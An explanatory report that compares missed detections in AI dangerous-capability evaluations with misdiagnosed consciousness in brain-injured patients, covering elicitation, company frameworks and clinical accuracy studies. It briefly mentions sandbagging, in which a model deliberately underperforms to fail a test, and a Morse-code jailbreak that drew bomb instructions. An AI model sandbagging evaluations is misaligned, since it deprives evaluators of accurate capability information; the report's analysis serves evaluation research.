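# How much structured protocols reduce missed detections in dangerous capability evaluations

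## What is a missed detection, at the bedside and in an AI evaluation?

A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do something that could cause severe harm, such as carrying out a cyberattack on its own or helping someone make a biological weapon. Testers can wrongly conclude that the model has such an ability, which is a false alarm, or that it lacks one, which is a missed detection.

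Doctors who examine people with severe brain injuries have long made another kind of missed detection, often judging conscious patients to be unconscious. Researchers have measured how often this happens and how much a written examination procedure reduces it. No comparable figures seem to exist for AI evaluations, so any conclusion about AI drawn from the clinical figures rests on analogy and holds only as far as the errors in the two fields have similar causes.

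### Who runs the tests, and what a negative result decides

AI companies, government institutes and independent groups all test the companies' models. Some tests are sets of difficult questions with known answers. Others measure how much a model helps people with a task, or have experts probe it freely. According to *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a proposed standard for reporting such tests, the tests underpin the companies' own safety policies, voluntary commitments to the White House and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. European law requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess biological risks, but according to GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, it gives them so much discretion over method that regulators struggle to compare companies' results.

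Pre-release AI evaluations are done quickly. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes an outside assessment of an OpenAI model's biological abilities. The evaluators received access on October 26, gave preliminary findings four days later and delivered their final report on November 13. OpenAI released the model on November 17.

The companies' own rules show most clearly what depends on an evaluation's result. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three areas (biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that speeds up AI research) and sets two thresholds in each, High and Critical. OpenAI must have safeguards in place before it releases a model that reaches High, and during development for a model that reaches Critical. It first runs automated tests, with score levels set in advance. If a model stays below those levels, an internal committee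 may conclude that the model lacks the capability and recommend "no further action". The committee can also ask for a deeper investigation, but the rules don't require it to.

Recent evaluations have placed models both above and below capability thresholds. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out Critical ability in a forthcoming model, Astra, and was pausing internal work with the model that did not meet stricter security controls. InfoQ's *GPT-6 Astra Is the First Model OpenAI Classifies as Critical for Cybersecurity* (2026) reported the firm rating a month later. In expert-led testing, the model had found unknown vulnerabilities in a browser and an operating system and built working exploits for them. In November, OpenAI placed the smaller GPT-6.2 Sol below High for AI self-improvement and its sibling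 GPT-6.2 Astra at High, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026).

Companies are not always confident in their own negative results. Anthropic (2026) determined in February that its model Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross a threshold for automating AI research, but said that confidently ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and relied on more subjective judgement than the company would like. It therefore published a sabotage risk report on the model, as it had promised to do for all its stronger models whether or not they crossed the threshold.

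### Why a failed task is weak evidence

A model that completes a dangerous task has the ability to do so. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) distinguishes this ability, which it calls competence, from performance, the successful display of the ability. A model can have the competence and still fail because it lacked a tool, reached its token limit, or misread an instruction.

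Elicitation means getting a model to show the most it can do, through prompts, tools, training or computing budget. OpenAI aims to run its evaluations at the highest system settings and with the best available scaffold, the software that gives a model tools and organises its steps. It also uses a version of the model that almost never refuses dangerous requests, because refusals can make a model look less capable than it is. For example, a model that could answer 60 of 100 test questions but refused every second one would score about 30 if refusals counted as wrong answers. SecureBio dealt with this by testing a variant without biological safeguards and by leaving refused questions out of the scores.

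Even careful elicitation establishes only a minimum for what a model can do. OpenAI regards any one-time effort as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling", because users keep finding better methods after the test. *Frontier Lag* (2026) argues that a capability claim that doesn't explain how testers elicited the capability is only a claim about a testing configuration. McCaslin and colleagues observe that readers of a published low score often cannot tell whether the model was weak, the elicitation was weak or the safeguards were still on.

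In 2024 Anthropic disclosed that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts, though it thought the risk of having seriously underestimated the model was low. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) describes a system that consistently gave bomb-building instructions to anyone who asked in Morse code, which nobody discovered until after the system's release. It also concludes that current tests are not sufficient to rule out a given harmful capability.

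### The patient who seems unconscious

Doctors sort patients with severe brain injuries mainly by what they can see at the bedside. Egawa, Ader and Claassen (2024), in *Recovery of consciousness after acute brain injury*, describe the states along two dimensions, wakefulness and awareness:

- In a coma, the eyes stay closed and the patient is neither awake nor aware.
- In a vegetative state, which many doctors now call unresponsive wakefulness syndrome, the patient wakes and sleeps but shows no sign of awareness. Blinking and startling at a noise do not count as signs, since both are reflexes.
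- In a minimally conscious state, signs of awareness are slight and inconsistent but reproducible. Some patients only follow a moving object with their eyes, while others also respond to language.
- Emergence from the minimally conscious state begins when the patient can communicate functionally or use objects for their purpose.

These categories describe behaviour, which can mislead. Some patients who show no response at the bedside have covert command-following, meaning that they obey instructions in ways that appear only in recordings of brain activity.

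Wrongly diagnosing a patient as vegetative can do grave harm. Schnakers, Vanhaudenhuyse and colleagues (2009) point out in *Diagnostic accuracy of the vegetative and minimally conscious state* that minimally conscious patients respond to painful stimulation with brain activity similar to that of healthy people, which suggests that they can feel pain. A doctor who believes that a patient feels nothing has less reason to treat pain. Minimally conscious patients also have a markedly better outlook than vegetative patients, so the diagnosis can affect whether families and doctors continue treatment. In one study of severe traumatic brain injury cited by Egawa and colleagues, doctors had withdrawn life-sustaining treatment from 70% of the patients who died, and the share ranged from 45% to 87% across hospitals. Those figures cover all withdrawals, whether or not the diagnosis was mistaken.

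Withdrawing treatment also hides a mistaken prognosis, because a patient who dies cannot go on to recover. Doctors in Japan seldom withdraw treatment, so such mistakes can be seen there. Egawa and colleagues describe a study there of unconscious stroke patients whom doctors had judged, within four days, to have no chance of meaningful recovery. Almost half died within six months, but three recovered enough to live at home and one returned to their former level of activity. A negative verdict in an AI evaluation can also hide a mistake, though less completely, because once a committee recommends no further action, the people best placed to find the ability have less reason to keep looking.

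### How the Coma Recovery Scale-Revised works

The Coma Recovery Scale-Revised (CRS-R) is a bedside examination for distinguishing the vegetative state from the minimally conscious state. It has 23 items on six subscales covering hearing, vision, movement, mouth and speech, communication, and arousal. Within each subscale, the lowest items are reflexes and the highest are acts that require thought, according to *Clinical Validation of the SECONDs Tool for Evaluating Disorders of Consciousness*. The examiner starts at the top of a subscale and works down until the patient meets the criteria for an item, according to *Actigraphy in brain-injured patients*. The six scores add up to a total between 0 and 23.

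The diagnosis depends on the pattern of scores. Schnakers and colleagues used these criteria:

| Subscale | Vegetative state (all six must hold) | Minimally conscious state (any one is enough) | Emergence (either one is enough) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auditory | 0–2 | 3–4 | |
| Visual | 0–1 | 2–5 | |
| Motor | 0–2 | 3–5 | 6 |
| Oromotor/verbal | 0–2 | 3 | |
| Communication | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Arousal | 0–2 | | |

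The criteria are deliberately asymmetric. A single sign of awareness on any of five subscales rules out the vegetative state, but diagnosing the vegetative state requires the examiner to have checked all five and found no such sign. The total score therefore cannot serve as a diagnosis. A patient with the highest permitted reflex score on every subscale has a total of 2 + 1 + 2 + 2 + 0 + 2 = 9 points and is still vegetative. Another patient, who fixes their gaze on an object (2 points on the visual subscale) and scores only 5 points elsewhere, has a total of 7 and is minimally conscious. *The influence of the CRS-R score on functional outcome* confirms the overlap, with totals of 7 to 9 occurring in both states.

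A response must also recur before it counts. For example, the examiner credits a patient with following a command only if the right movement appears on at least 3 of 4 trials. Schnakers and colleagues cite this rule as a protection against false alarms, but it can also cause missed detections. Suppose that trials are independent and that an unconscious patient happens to make the right movement on one trial in ten. That patient has about a 0.4% chance of passing. A conscious patient who manages the movement half of the time has only a 31% chance (5/16), so one round of testing on that item would miss such a patient more than two times in three.

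### Counting the errors

A yes-or-no test for something that is either present or absent has four possible outcomes. The table shows them for an invented group of 100 cases, 10 of which are truly positive. The cases could be patients who may be conscious or AI models that may have a certain dangerous ability.

| | Truly positive | Truly negative | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test positive | 8 (detected) | 9 (false alarms) | 17 |
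| Test negative | 2 (missed) | 81 (rightly cleared) | 83 |
| All | 10 | 90 | 100 |

The miss rate, or false negative rate, is the share of true cases that test negative, here 2 of 10, or 20%. The false alarm rate is the share of true non-cases that test positive, here 9 of 90, or 10%. The false omission rate is the share of all negative results that are wrong, here 2 of 83, or 2.4%.

Now give the same test to another 100 cases, 80 of them truly positive. With the same 20% miss rate it misses 16, and with the same 10% false alarm rate it rightly clears 18 of the 20 others. There are now 34 negative results, and 16 of them, or 47%, are wrong. The test has not changed at all. In general, if *p* is the proportion of true cases, *m* the miss rate and *f* the false alarm rate, then

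share of negatives that are wrong = *pm* / (*pm* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*)).

The two measures are easy to confuse. Schnakers and colleagues report that 41% of patients with an everyday diagnosis of vegetative state showed signs of awareness on the CRS-R. That figure is the share of negative diagnoses that were wrong, and the miss rate can't be read directly from it. The formula also implies that as AI models improve and a larger proportion of them have a given ability, a negative result from an unchanged test will become less and less trustworthy.

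Calculating any of these rates requires knowing the truth, so in practice researchers count a test's errors against a better test, called the reference standard. Similarly, one of the definitions of diagnostic error collected by AHRQ, the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, counts a diagnosis as missed if later, more definitive information shows that it was. If the reference standard overlooks the same patients as the test, those cases aren't counted as missed, and the measured miss rate is too low. The reference standard can also overlook patients whom the test detects. Schnakers and colleagues note that if everyday diagnosis were the standard for judging the CRS-R, signs of awareness that only the scale picked up would count as false alarms.

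For an AI model, the nearest thing to a reference standard is usually a later test of the same model with stronger elicitation. Success on the later test proves that the earlier negative result was wrong, but a model that fails again may still have the capability.

### Procedure, repetition and training

A fixed procedure makes examiners less likely to skip a step. Without one, a care team that watches a patient during the day may never hold up a mirror to see whether the patient's eyes follow it, and a hurried AI team may never give the model a second attempt. Written rules include these steps and define in advance what counts as a positive result. McCaslin and colleagues similarly want model reports to state which scores would "rule in" or "rule out" a capability. Rules also help examiners agree with each other. *Clinical Validation of the SECONDs Tool for Evaluating Disorders of Consciousness*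 cites a Japanese validation study of the CRS-R in which agreement between raters reached 0.92, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. However, two examiners who follow the same incomplete procedure can agree and still miss the same patient.

Repeating a test reduces the chance of missing an ability that appears only some of the time. Alertness in brain-injured patients rises and falls, so a patient who does not respond in one examination may respond later the same day. AI models also vary, and a model can fail on one run and succeed on the next with the same prompt. Further attempts help to the extent that the failures are independent of one another. They do not help if the test leaves out a tool that the model needs every time.

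Trained examiners guard against mistakes in carrying out a sound procedure. At the bedside, an examiner has to judge whether a patient's eyes followed a target or drifted. In an AI evaluation, someone has to notice when the model failed because its software tools crashed, or when a grader marked an unusual but correct answer as wrong.

Careful, repeated testing cannot prevent some misses. A conscious patient who is completely paralysed shows no behaviour that even an expert could score, in any number of examinations. A model that deliberately underperforms (known as sandbagging) can fail a well-designed test on every run.

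## How many missed diagnoses did a structured coma scale catch?

Researchers were counting wrong diagnoses of the vegetative state before the Coma Recovery Scale-Revised existed. *Accuracy of Diagnosis of Persistent Vegetative State* (Childs et al., 1993) reviewed five years of referrals to a brain injury rehabilitation programme. Of the 49 patients who arrived more than a month after their injury with a diagnosis of coma or persistent vegetative state, 18 (37%) had an inaccurate diagnosis. Childs and colleagues suspected that the causes were confused terminology, too little extended observation, and examiners without the skill or training to assess such patients.

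In *Misdiagnosis of the vegetative state* (1996), Andrews, Murphy and colleagues reviewed the records of 40 patients whom doctors had sent to a British rehabilitation unit as vegetative, and concluded that 17 (43%) had been conscious on arrival. Occupational therapists had worked with each patient for two half-hour sessions a day over six weeks, looking for any movement large enough to press a touch-sensitive buzzer. Pressing the buzzer was the only useful movement that 15 of the 17 could make. Eleven of the 17 could do mental arithmetic, and eight eventually composed letters to relatives. Doctors had treated three of the 17 as vegetative for more than four years.

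Both studies compared a referring doctor's diagnosis with a specialist unit's judgement. They found that errors were common, but did not show how many a written scale would have prevented.

### One examination each

Schnakers and colleagues tested the CRS-R in Belgium between October 2005 and January 2007. Their 103 patients were in intensive care, neurology and rehabilitation units. Forty-six were in the acute stage, an average of 12 days after injury, and the other 57 were an average of 22 months after injury. Each patient's team, including doctors, nurses and therapists, first agreed on a diagnosis from its daily observations, or recorded the diagnosis as uncertain if any member disagreed. One of two experienced researchers then examined the patient once with the CRS-R.

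Of the 44 patients the teams had unanimously judged vegetative, 18 (41%) showed signs of awareness on the scale, as did 16 of the 18 patients (89%) with an uncertain diagnosis. The teams also misdiagnosed 4 of the 41 patients they called minimally conscious, who had already emerged from that state.

Teams most often missed purposeful eye movements. Among the 18 patients wrongly called vegetative, five followed a moving target with their eyes and three fixed their gaze on something, with no other sign of awareness. Four responded to a spoken command, four met several criteria, and the remaining two showed a purposeful reaction to pain or an automatic movement.

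To get from the 41%, a share of negative diagnoses, to the miss rate, one has to count all the conscious patients, including those whom the teams recognised:

| Team's diagnosis | Patients | Conscious on the CRS-R | Vegetative on the CRS-R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vegetative | 44 | 18 | 26 |
| Uncertain | 18 | 16 | 2 |
| Minimally conscious | 41 | 41 (assumed) | 0 (assumed) |
| All | 103 | 75 | 28 |

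The teams called 18 of 75 conscious patients vegetative, a miss rate of 24%. If an uncertain diagnosis also counts as a miss, the rate is 45% (34 of 75). Which rate is fairer depends on what happens after an uncertain diagnosis, because an unsure team has a reason to examine the patient again, but the patient may still go without pain relief in the meantime.

Two figures in the "minimally conscious" row are assumed because the paper does not report how many "minimally conscious" patients scored as vegetative. Wade also points out this omission in *How often is the diagnosis of the permanent vegetative state incorrect?* The assumption has little effect on the result. If five of the 41 patients were in fact vegetative, the two miss rates would be 26% and 49%.

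### One examination against five

A study in Hangzhou, China, allows a more direct estimate, because it compared both everyday diagnosis and a single CRS-R examination with the same, stricter standard. *The misdiagnosis of prolonged disorders of consciousness by a clinical consensus* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2020) enrolled 137 patients at least 28 days after a brain injury. The clinicians in charge diagnosed each patient based on behaviour in hospital, physical examinations and their own experience. At least two experienced clinical psychologists then examined each patient with the CRS-R five or more times over the following week. The best result from that week became the final diagnosis.

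| | Conscious on repeated CRS-R | Vegetative on repeated CRS-R | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians: conscious | 47 | 1 | 48 |
| Clinicians: vegetative | 35 | 54 | 89 |
| First CRS-R: conscious | 70 | 0 | 70 |
| First CRS-R: vegetative | 12 | 55 | 67 |

Repeated testing identified 82 conscious patients. The clinicians had missed 35 of them (43%), and the first CRS-R examination missed 12 (15%). One structured examination caught 23 of the clinicians' 35 misses, or about two thirds. With only 35 patients, sampling error alone means the true share could be anywhere from about half to about four fifths. The share of vegetative diagnoses that were wrong also fell, from 39% (35 of 89) to 18% (12 of 67).

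The 38.2% misdiagnosis rate in the paper's abstract is 34 misdiagnosed patients divided by 89 vegetative diagnoses, so it is again a share of negatives. The paper's text instead describes it as the percentage of minimally conscious patients whom clinicians misdiagnosed. The figure also leaves out a thirty-fifth patient, whom clinicians thought vegetative but who had fully emerged from the minimally conscious state.

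The clinicians' miss rate of 43% is close to the higher of the two Belgian figures. The Hangzhou study had no "uncertain" category, so clinicians had to give doubtful cases a definite diagnosis and presumably called some vegetative. But a single CRS-R examination overturned only 26% of vegetative diagnoses in Hangzhou (23 of 89), against 41% in Belgium. Wang and colleagues think clinicians may have come to understand these conditions better in the decade between the studies.

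### Have other studies found the same?

Evidence from the Netherlands is less encouraging about progress. Van Erp, Lavrijsen and colleagues (2015), in *The Vegetative State*, asked hospitals, nursing homes, rehabilitation centres and hospices across the country to report every vegetative patient in their care on 1 May 2012. A researcher then examined the patients with the CRS-R. Of 41 whom the treating doctor still considered vegetative, 17 (41%) showed signs of consciousness. Eleven were at the lower end of the minimally conscious state, four could follow commands, and two were fully conscious. Only one of the institutions the researcher visited used a dedicated consciousness scale routinely.

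*Conscious While Being Considered in an Unresponsive Wakefulness Syndrome for 20 Years* (Vanhaudenhuyse, Charland-Verville and colleagues, 2018) lists another comparison between everyday diagnosis and the CRS-R, in which 18 of 51 vegetative diagnoses (35%) were wrong. Wade pooled five older and newer studies and found an error rate of 34% (80 of 236). The lowest rate among those studies, 18%, comes from a survey of four American nursing homes.

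A more recent Dutch study shows that everyday diagnosis can also do better than a single examination. Overbeek, van Erp and colleagues (2023), in *Prevalence of the Minimally Conscious State Among Institutionalized Patients in the Netherlands*, identified 32 minimally conscious patients. An experienced physician examined each patient once with the CRS-R and found no sign of consciousness in eight (25%). The treating doctors had correctly considered all eight minimally conscious. For seven of them, the doctors could draw on an earlier series of CRS-R examinations, and the eighth consistently reacted emotionally to care. By 2021 the Netherlands was sending almost all new patients of this kind through a specialised chain of care, so these doctors knew far more about their patients than the teams in the older studies did. By comparison, a single examination in Hangzhou missed 12 of the 73 patients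 (16%) whose final diagnosis was minimally conscious.

### What else could explain the difference?

Some of the apparent errors may have been correct diagnoses of patients who later regained consciousness. This objection is strongest for the early studies. Halliday, Formby and Cookson (2015), in *An Assessment of the Court's Role*, an article on English law, point out that Childs and colleagues included patients who were still within the normal period for recovery. The same was true of 9 of the 16 misdiagnosed patients for whom Andrews and colleagues published individual data. Halliday and colleagues add that doctors may diagnose less carefully for a referral than for a decision to withdraw feeding.

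Andrews and colleagues tried to avoid counting late recoveries as misdiagnoses. They left out anyone admitted within six months of injury, and they counted patients as misdiagnosed only if they followed commands consistently within six weeks of admission, except for one man whose usable shoulder shrug took the unit itself 25 weeks to find. In an earlier group of their patients who had recovered late, none had responded during the first six weeks. A further 13 of the 40 patients emerged slowly during the programme and were not counted as errors. Van Erp, Aben and colleagues (2019), in *Unexpected emergence from the vegetative state*, likewise attribute unexpected late awakenings to delayed discovery rather than late recovery.

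Recovery is unlikely to explain the Belgian result, because the teams reported their diagnoses just before the CRS-R examination and included observations from the previous 24 hours. In Hangzhou, a week was long enough for a few patients to improve. But even if the 12 patients whom only the later examinations found conscious had all recovered during that week, the clinicians would still have missed 23 of the 70 who were conscious at the first examination, or 33%. The study also included 27 supposedly vegetative patients who were past the usual time limits for recovery, which are three months after a non-traumatic injury and twelve months after a traumatic one. Six of them showed signs of consciousness at the first examination, and nine had done so by the end of the week.

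Examiner bias is harder to dismiss. The Belgian researchers knew each team's diagnosis before they examined the patient, and Schnakers and colleagues accept that this may have led them to overestimate the scale's sensitivity. They reply that the risk is limited because the scale requires repeated responses. This does prevent an examiner from counting a single twitch, but someone who expects to find a mistake can still score each trial generously. The Dutch researcher in 2012 also knew that doctors had reported every patient as vegetative, and Wang and colleagues describe no blinding. A study in which examiners did not know the previous diagnosis, as Schnakers and colleagues suggested, would settle the matter fairly cheaply.

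The reference standard creates errors in both directions. The Belgian study used a single examination as its standard, which certainly missed some patients. In Hangzhou, clinicians and the first CRS-R both judged 66 patients vegetative, and 12 of them showed signs of consciousness later in the week. If the same proportion held in Belgium, there would be about 5 missed patients in addition to the 18, and the lower miss rate would rise from 24% to 29% (23 of 80).

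The Hangzhou standard was stricter, but it consisted of repeated examinations on the same scale, including the first. Any sign of consciousness on the first day automatically counted as correct, so no result from the first examination could be counted as a false alarm. Taking the best of at least five results also makes false alarms more likely. If an unconscious patient had a 2% risk of being wrongly rated conscious in each examination, five independent examinations would raise that risk to nearly 10%.

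Conscious patients who never respond at the bedside cause the opposite problem, because they aren't counted as misses for either the clinicians or the scale. If 10 of the 54 patients whom everyone agreed were vegetative had been conscious, the clinicians' miss rate would have risen from 43% to 49% (45 of 92), and that of a single CRS-R from 15% to 24% (22 of 92). One examination would then have caught about half of the clinicians' misses instead of two thirds. The "two thirds" is therefore best read as a share of only those misses that repeated bedside testing could have revealed.

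Wade's more basic objection is that some of the signs do not prove awareness at all. Wade argues that following an object with the eyes is not valid evidence of consciousness. Wade also regards the line between vegetative and minimally conscious as an artificial division of a continuous range, with many "misdiagnosed" patients only just past it. Wade concludes that the widely quoted 40% misrepresents the data and that clinically significant errors are probably rare.

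Discounting visual signs of consciousness would cut the number of wrong diagnoses roughly in half. If the eight Belgian patients who showed only eye movements were counted as vegetative, 10 of 44 vegetative diagnoses would be wrong, or 23%. In Hangzhou, 26 of the 34 patients reclassified as minimally conscious showed a visual sign, but many showed other signs too. Discounting the visual signs there would leave between 17 and 22 wrong diagnoses out of 89, or 19% to 25% (the published counts do not allow an exact figure).

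An even stricter count includes only patients who followed a command or did something more advanced. At least 4 of the 44 in Belgium (9%) and 6 of the 41 in the Netherlands (15%) did so. These misses are closer to the errors Wade considers significant, and they seem too common to call "rare". Wade still recommends routine use of the CRS-R, so both sides want doctors to use the scale but disagree about how serious the misses are.

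None of these studies randomly assigned patients or wards to the scale. In each study, specialists who had set aside time used the scale, while busy clinicians worked without it. Some of the gain may therefore come from the specialists' experience and attention. To isolate the scale's effect, researchers would have to give it to ordinary staff on some wards and not on others, then have blinded specialists examine all the patients.

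### Which parts of the scale help?

Adopting the CRS-R changes what a team looks for, what it accepts as a response, and usually how it prepares the patient. The published comparisons only partly separate the effects of these changes.

The best evidence concerns which signs a scale tests. *Validation to Brazilian Portuguese of the coma recovery scale-revised* (2024) compared the CRS-R with two other standardised scales. The Glasgow Coma Scale, which hospitals everywhere use to grade the severity of a brain injury, has no item for following or fixing on an object with the eyes, and it missed those signs in seven patients (23%). A newer scale called FOUR tests whether the eyes follow an object but not whether they fix on one, and it missed signs in two patients (7%). All three scales have written rules, so the most likely reason for the difference is which signs each one tests.

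The Hangzhou results lead to the same conclusion. Clinicians there missed 43% of the conscious patients even though nearly every patient had a Glasgow score, so a standard procedure offers little protection against missed diagnoses if it omits the informative test.

Schnakers and colleagues argue that using any scale helps, but their figures do not establish this. Staff had scored all 46 acute patients on the Glasgow scale, and only 4 of these patients were misdiagnosed (9%), compared with 9 of the 30 chronic patients whose teams used no scale (30%). But acute and chronic patients differ in many other ways. It would be fairer to compare those 30 patients with the other 27 chronic patients, whose teams did use a scale. The paper gives no error count for the 27, but subtraction gives 5 errors (19%) if only false diagnoses of the vegetative state count, and 9 (33%) if the four patients whose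 emergence went unnoticed are included. By the second count, teams that used a scale did no better than teams that did not.

Fixed criteria for what counts as a response probably help too. In several of the Dutch cases from 2012, staff had seen the decisive behaviour without recognising what it meant. One patient followed a mirror with the eyes, and another had been able to catch a ball for years, which those around the patient considered a reflex. Among the Belgian patients with uncertain diagnoses, 16 of 18 turned out to be conscious once an examiner applied explicit rules, which also suggests that such criteria help. However, Schnakers and colleagues did not record who had disagreed or why, so the rules may have settled a disagreement about behaviour staff had already seen, or the examination may have brought out new behaviour.

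Vanhaudenhuyse and colleagues describe an extreme case. A man suffered a brain injury in a car accident in 1992, and six weeks later a nurse reported that he had moved his right hand on command, but his diagnosis did not change. Twenty years later, the family of the patient in the next bed suspected that the man was conscious, and his doctor referred him to a specialist centre. He followed simple commands in all seven CRS-R examinations there in one week. A single hand movement would not have met the scale's three-out-of-four rule, but staff following such a rule would have repeated the command and counted his responses. Vanhaudenhuyse and colleagues also blame the knowledge of the time, as doctors had no agreed criteria for the minimally conscious state until 2002.

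Examiners also need the patient to be awake. Murtaugh and Shapiro Rosenbaum (2023), in *Clinical application of recommendations for neurobehavioral assessment in disorders of consciousness*, report that the American Academy of Neurology advises doctors to raise a patient's alertness before testing, especially when it seems low. They note that factors such as sedating drugs, infections, poor positioning and noise can hide a response. In the 2021 Dutch study, all eight patients whom the single examination missed had low arousal, meaning that they opened their eyes only when stimulated. Five of the 24 patients whom it did not miss had low arousal. The association is striking, but nobody tested whether rousing the eight missed patients would have changed their scores.

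The choice of stimulus also affects how patients respond. Wang and colleagues cite research showing that minimally conscious patients followed a moving mirror better than a moving person or object, and the European Academy of Neurology now recommends a mirror for this item. Other studies they cite found that patients turned towards their own name more readily than other sounds. A double-blind randomised trial found that patients more often showed they could use an object when it was their own. This is the only randomised trial discussed here, and it concerns emergence from the minimally conscious state, a higher threshold than the one between vegetative and conscious.

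In the 2012 Dutch survey, examiners tried relatives' voices, family pictures, the smell of chocolate and a patient's dog. One patient gave a reproducible response only to an ice cream, which the standard scale items alone would not have detected. Another patient, whose doctor had been unsure, communicated only with a nephew.

In the Hangzhou study, Wang and colleagues asked families what interested each patient and chose stimuli according to how the patient had responded so far. Better-chosen stimuli, as well as repetition, may partly explain the 12 extra patients they found after the first examination.

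### Can a shorter scale do the same work?

Many wards do not use the CRS-R, partly because of the time it takes. An examination usually takes 25 to 40 minutes, according to *Clinical Validation of the SECONDs Tool for Evaluating Disorders of Consciousness*, and the examiner needs specific training. But five items identify the vast majority of minimally conscious patients: fixing the gaze, following with the eyes, moving on command, automatic movements and locating a painful stimulus. Wang and colleagues recommend the same five as a minimum for daily care.

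SECONDs is a shorter, eight-item scale built around those five. In the Argentine validation study, one physiotherapist examined 29 patients with SECONDs and another examined them with the CRS-R, 40 to 60 minutes apart and in random order. Neither knew the other's result. They reached the same diagnosis in 25 of the 29 cases, and SECONDs took a median of 10 minutes, compared with 15 for the CRS-R.

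When the researchers also separated minimally conscious patients who understood language from those who did not, the two scales gave different diagnoses for five patients. SECONDs gave the higher diagnosis for three of them and the CRS-R for two. Some disagreement is expected because alertness can change within an hour. There was no sign that SECONDs, the shorter scale, missed more, but only ten of the 29 patients had initially been diagnosed as conscious, too few to reveal a modest difference in miss rates.

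## Which conscious patients does the structured scale still miss?

A patient can show awareness on the Coma Recovery Scale-Revised only by moving or speaking. *Consciousness in Neurocritical Care Cohort Study Using fMRI and EEG (CONNECT-ME)*, a hospital study protocol, says that any bedside examination requires the patient to be awake, have the drive to act, and be able to move enough for an examiner to see, all at the moment of testing. Some conscious patients can never move enough. One suspected cause is damage to the fibres that link the thalamus, a relay station deep in the brain, to the cortex, according to *The Covert Consciousness Dilemma* (McDonough, 2026).

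### How doctors test for covert command-following

In 2006 researchers asked a woman in a vegetative state to imagine playing tennis, and then to imagine walking through the rooms of her house. They recorded her brain activity with functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks blood flow to active regions. Her scans matched those of healthy volunteers doing the same tasks. Other groups later adapted the test to electroencephalography (EEG), which measures the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp and can be done at the bedside.

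A typical fMRI test alternates short periods of imagining and rest. *Functional MRI Motor Imagery Tasks to Detect Command Following* (Bodien, Giacino and Edlow, 2017) used 24-second blocks, with a reminder every six seconds to keep going. A computer then compared activity during imagining and rest in the brain areas that plan movement. A patient counted as positive if part of those areas passed a statistical threshold and the active share was not below the normal range for healthy volunteers. EEG tests work similarly, with software that either compares the strength of brain rhythms during commands and rest or learns to tell the two apart.

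Critics of the 2006 study objected that hearing the word "tennis" might activate the brain automatically. *Ethics of neuroimaging after serious brain injury* replies that the activity lasts for 30 seconds, until the patient is told to relax, and lies outside the areas that process sound. Healthy people who heard the same words without the instruction did not show the pattern. At least three patients have also communicated through mental imagery, and patients have correctly answered questions about their own lives, which is hard to explain as a reflex.

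Researchers have used 25 different names for this condition. An international panel of experts surveyed by Schnakers, Overbeek and colleagues (2025) in *Consensus on covert awareness* settled on "covert awareness". The narrower term "covert command-following" describes what the tests measure.

### One in four, or one in five?

*Cognitive Motor Dissociation in Disorders of Consciousness* (Bodien, Allanson and colleagues, 2024) is the largest study. Six specialist centres in several countries pooled data collected between 2006 and 2023 on 353 adults. Each had at least one CRS-R examination and an fMRI or EEG test within seven days of it. The bedside examiners did not know the brain test results, a precaution missing from most of the earlier misdiagnosis studies.

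Of the 241 patients who neither obeyed commands nor spoke intelligibly at the bedside, 60 (25%) responded to commands on fMRI, EEG or both. That figure combines two groups:

| CRS-R result | Patients | Positive on fMRI or EEG |
|---|---|---|
| Coma or vegetative state | 140 | 28 (20%) |
| Minimally conscious, no command-following | 101 | 32 (32%) |
| Minimally conscious, with command-following or speech | 77 | 26 (34%) |
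| Emerged from the minimally conscious state | 35 | 17 (49%) |

The scale had already identified the 101 patients in the second row as conscious, usually from signs such as eye movements. The brain tests revealed more ability in them than anyone could see, but not a missed diagnosis of consciousness. The tests therefore contradicted 20% of the "unconscious" verdicts. Later papers sometimes overlook this distinction. *Can she hear me?* (Hawkins, 2026), for instance, applies the figure of one in four to patients diagnosed as vegetative.

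The 20% is close to earlier results. Two meta-analyses cited in the 2025 expert survey estimated that 14% to 17% of vegetative patients are covertly aware. *Towards the use of functional near-infrared spectroscopy as an assessment tool* reported covert awareness in 7 of 50 patients (14%) without behavioural signs of awareness, using a third technique that shines near-infrared light through the skull to measure blood oxygen.

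However, among patients without visible command-following, the share who tested positive ranged from 2% at one centre to 45% at another. The centres used different tasks and analyses, and they saw different patients. Covert responses appeared in 36% of patients with traumatic injuries but only 9% of those whose brains had lost oxygen, mostly after cardiac arrest. Some centres enrolled consecutive patients in intensive care, while others relied on families to volunteer relatives who had survived for months or years. Clinicians therefore cannot assume that one in five vegetative patients on their own ward is covertly following commands.

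The number of tests also mattered. Among the patients without visible command-following, 18% were positive when tested with fMRI alone, 13% with EEG alone, and 46% with both. If the two tests worked independently at those separate rates, using both would find only about 29%, so the patients who had both tests, or the centres that ran them, must have differed in some other way too.

### The brain tests miss most patients who obey commands

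Bodien and colleagues ran the same tests on 112 patients who could obey commands or speak at the bedside. Only 43 (38%) tested positive, so the more sophisticated tests missed 69 patients who were plainly conscious.

Healthy volunteers do much better, with 70% to 100% testing positive in the studies the centres used to check their methods. The tasks are harder than squeezing a hand once. A patient has to hear and understand the instruction, remember it, and keep concentrating for minutes, and brain injury can damage any of those abilities. The centres also set strict statistical thresholds to avoid false alarms, which leads to more misses.

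The choice of task can also change the result. Bodien, Giacino and Edlow asked ten patients and ten healthy volunteers to imagine playing tennis and to imagine squeezing a hand. The tennis task detected a response in nine of the volunteers, and the hand-squeezing task in seven. But among the three patients who obeyed commands at the bedside, the hand-squeezing task detected a response in two and the tennis task in none. Five of the ten patients responded to one of the tasks, and none responded to both.

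Hawkins describes a patient who showed no response in another fMRI study but later recovered and reported that she had understood the task and tried to do it. *Detecting Awareness in the Vegetative State* (Cruse, Chennu and colleagues, 2012) argues that such a result should be called "null" rather than negative, because it does not show whether the patient was aware.

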